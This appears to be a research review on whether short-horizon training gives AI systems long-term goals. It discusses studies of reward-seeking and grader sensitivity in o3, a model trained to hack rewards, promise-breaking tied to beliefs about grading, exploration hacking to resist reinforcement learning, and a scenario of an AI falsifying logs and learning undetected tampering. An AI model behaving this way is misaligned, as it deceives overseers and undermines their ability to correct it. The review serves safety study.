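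### Imitation and forecasts

A language model trained to predict the next word has a very short task, but to predict what a chief executive will write next, it may have to represent a ten-year plan. If it then acts as that executive, it could pursue the plan. Christiano has pointed out that models trained on next-word prediction already understand the world's long-term dynamics reasonably well. This shows that they know about long plans, but they would also have to pursue such plans for short-horizon training to produce long-horizon behaviour.

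Tests of a model's stated time preferences reveal little about whether short-horizon training produces short-horizon behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the label "myopic-reward" to a set of test items about choices between smaller immediate rewards and larger delayed ones. The researchers instruct the model to answer as someone who favours one or the other. A model that plays either character on request could have goals over any time horizon, or no goals beyond the conversation.

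*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examined the quality of models' work rather than their stated preferences alone. Seven language models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each model wrote two versions of the same piece and was told that success would bring about a different outcome for each, such as saving lives in one country or another. Judges who didn't know about the outcomes compared the two versions. The models did not reliably do better work for the outcomes they preferred. This is some evidence against the idea that far-sighted preferences acquired by imitation direct what a model does, but the models may not have believed that an essay would save lives.

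An agent could also acquire long-term goals through an evaluator's forecasts. Suppose a programmer rates each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. An agent that learns to predict user growth can find features that earn high ratings, so training reinforces whatever makes it aim for growth. The agent may end up wanting growth, even though each training episode ended with the rating.

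But a system can plan for a distant result without wanting it. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote *Scheming AIs*, imagines asking an AI for a legal and ethical way to make a billion dollars within a year. The AI wants only immediate reward, and the person can recognise a good next step but couldn't have devised one. The AI's best strategy may be to propose steps that actually lead to the billion dollars. If the person is easy to fool, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, not plans for the AI to take over. Wanting a high rating and wanting the distant result lead to different behaviour when the rating is wrong. If a feature would impress the programmer but drive users away, a system that wants a high rating will propose it, while one that wants growth won't.

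### Testing what a language model pursues

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested a similar conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). Because models may distrust a prompt's description of how they will be graded, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader, the program or model that scores its answers, rewards a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the "grader gap" is 60 points in the grader's favour.

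They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed close to zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether it kept its promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, far more so in the late version than in the early one.

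To check the method, they also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader. It doesn't show how long the model's horizon is, because a model may seek a high score for its own sake or to avoid modification and gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both. A test of the horizon could keep the grader's preference fixed and vary only what the model believes will follow from a high score. For example, one copy could believe that its score will decide whether developers retrain it, while another believes that nothing will follow. The two copies would have a reason to behave differently only if the model had longer-term goals.

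*Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines whether language models can resist reinforcement learning by controlling which behaviours they try. A system that optimises only for its present score would gain nothing by resisting.

### What a one-step agent needs to know

A system can't carry out a long plan without knowing what its actions lead to, so an agent that never learned this would be fairly safe whatever its goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines which agents must have this knowledge. Its environments have finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Given any goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

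Their first theorem states that someone who can see only what the agent would do for each goal can work out estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, one sub-goal could be for an engine to start at most $k$ times in 100 attempts, and the other for it to start more than $k$ times. If a good agent switches between them at around $k=70$, the engine starts about 70% of the time. For a probability of 0.5 and $\delta=0.1$, the error in the estimate is at most 0.075 when $n=101$ and 0.0075 when $n=10{,}001$.

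The second theorem concerns agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices don't restrict any of these probabilities to a range narrower than 0 to 1. An agent that wants a light to come on at the next step presses whichever of two buttons is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. If they are equal, either choice is optimal.

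The theorem shows that a one-step agent doesn't need a model of its environment, but it may have one anyway, as language models do. The first theorem applies however the agent was trained, so if one-step training with good forecasts produces an agent that can achieve many long goals, that agent must contain the knowledge needed to plan for them. Short-horizon training therefore can't make an agent good at a wide range of long tasks while keeping it ignorant of long-term consequences.

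Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. But Carlsmith thinks people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a dangerous long-term optimiser, and this would be easier if the agent already had an accurate model.

### Pressure to lengthen the horizon

Developers may also give up short horizons on purpose. Christiano describes a company that trains an AI to write software and judges the software by its results in the first hour after release. This rewards software that hides faults, for instance by falsifying logs. Weeks later, the company discovers the falsified logs, labels them as bad behaviour and trains the AI on those labels. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to tamper only in ways the company wouldn't notice later. In the second case, training has lengthened the AI's horizon,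 and further rounds could lengthen it until the remaining failures are too large to correct.

Selection could do this even if no system changed its goals. Suppose 5% of systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, and the other 95% have short-term goals and tamper. If later checks catch and remove 90% of the tamperers, the share with long-term goals rises to about a third. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same methods.

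The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that companies already pursue distant goals through short-term measures. Managers may care about profit ten years from now, but they ask engineers for a faster website or more clicks. He thinks the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-term schemes to work, so each change should produce a measurable gain that people can understand. He suggests that separate AI systems could propose, write, test and evaluate software, each with its own objective. He would also avoid training them on the results of their deployed work.

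Christiano agreed that developers will probably divide work in this way, but he had doubts about people overseeing systems that know much more than they do. He compared this to laypeople judging arguments between senior engineers who care only about looking good today. He thought people can rely on such experts because the experts build trust over long periods, and that training on problems that come to light later would bring back the longer goals. He was content with a 75% chance that the problem doesn't arise but thought 99% hard to defend. Another participant expected companies to take care because tampering, like employee dishonesty, would hurt their profits. That would encourage them to fix the tampering, but not necessarily in a way that keeps the horizon short.

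Carlsmith sees a more direct pressure in customers' demand for long-term results. Even training a chatbot to be harmless involves long-term consequences, since developers want it to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for a decade. He still thinks short-horizon systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and writing papers that people can check.

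After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which fits the start of Christiano's story. Researchers also now deliberately train models across episodes, as in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026). None of this shows that the resulting systems have goals that extend beyond their training.

Cost, however, favours shorter training episodes. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models, limits its 303 standard tasks to 512 steps to keep each training example affordable, and adds 59 extended tasks that allow longer episodes. It trains models on the standard tasks and uses the full version of one long survival game to study how agents explore and prepare. But 512 steps is still far longer than MONA's single step, and limits set by cost are likely to rise as computing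 gets cheaper.
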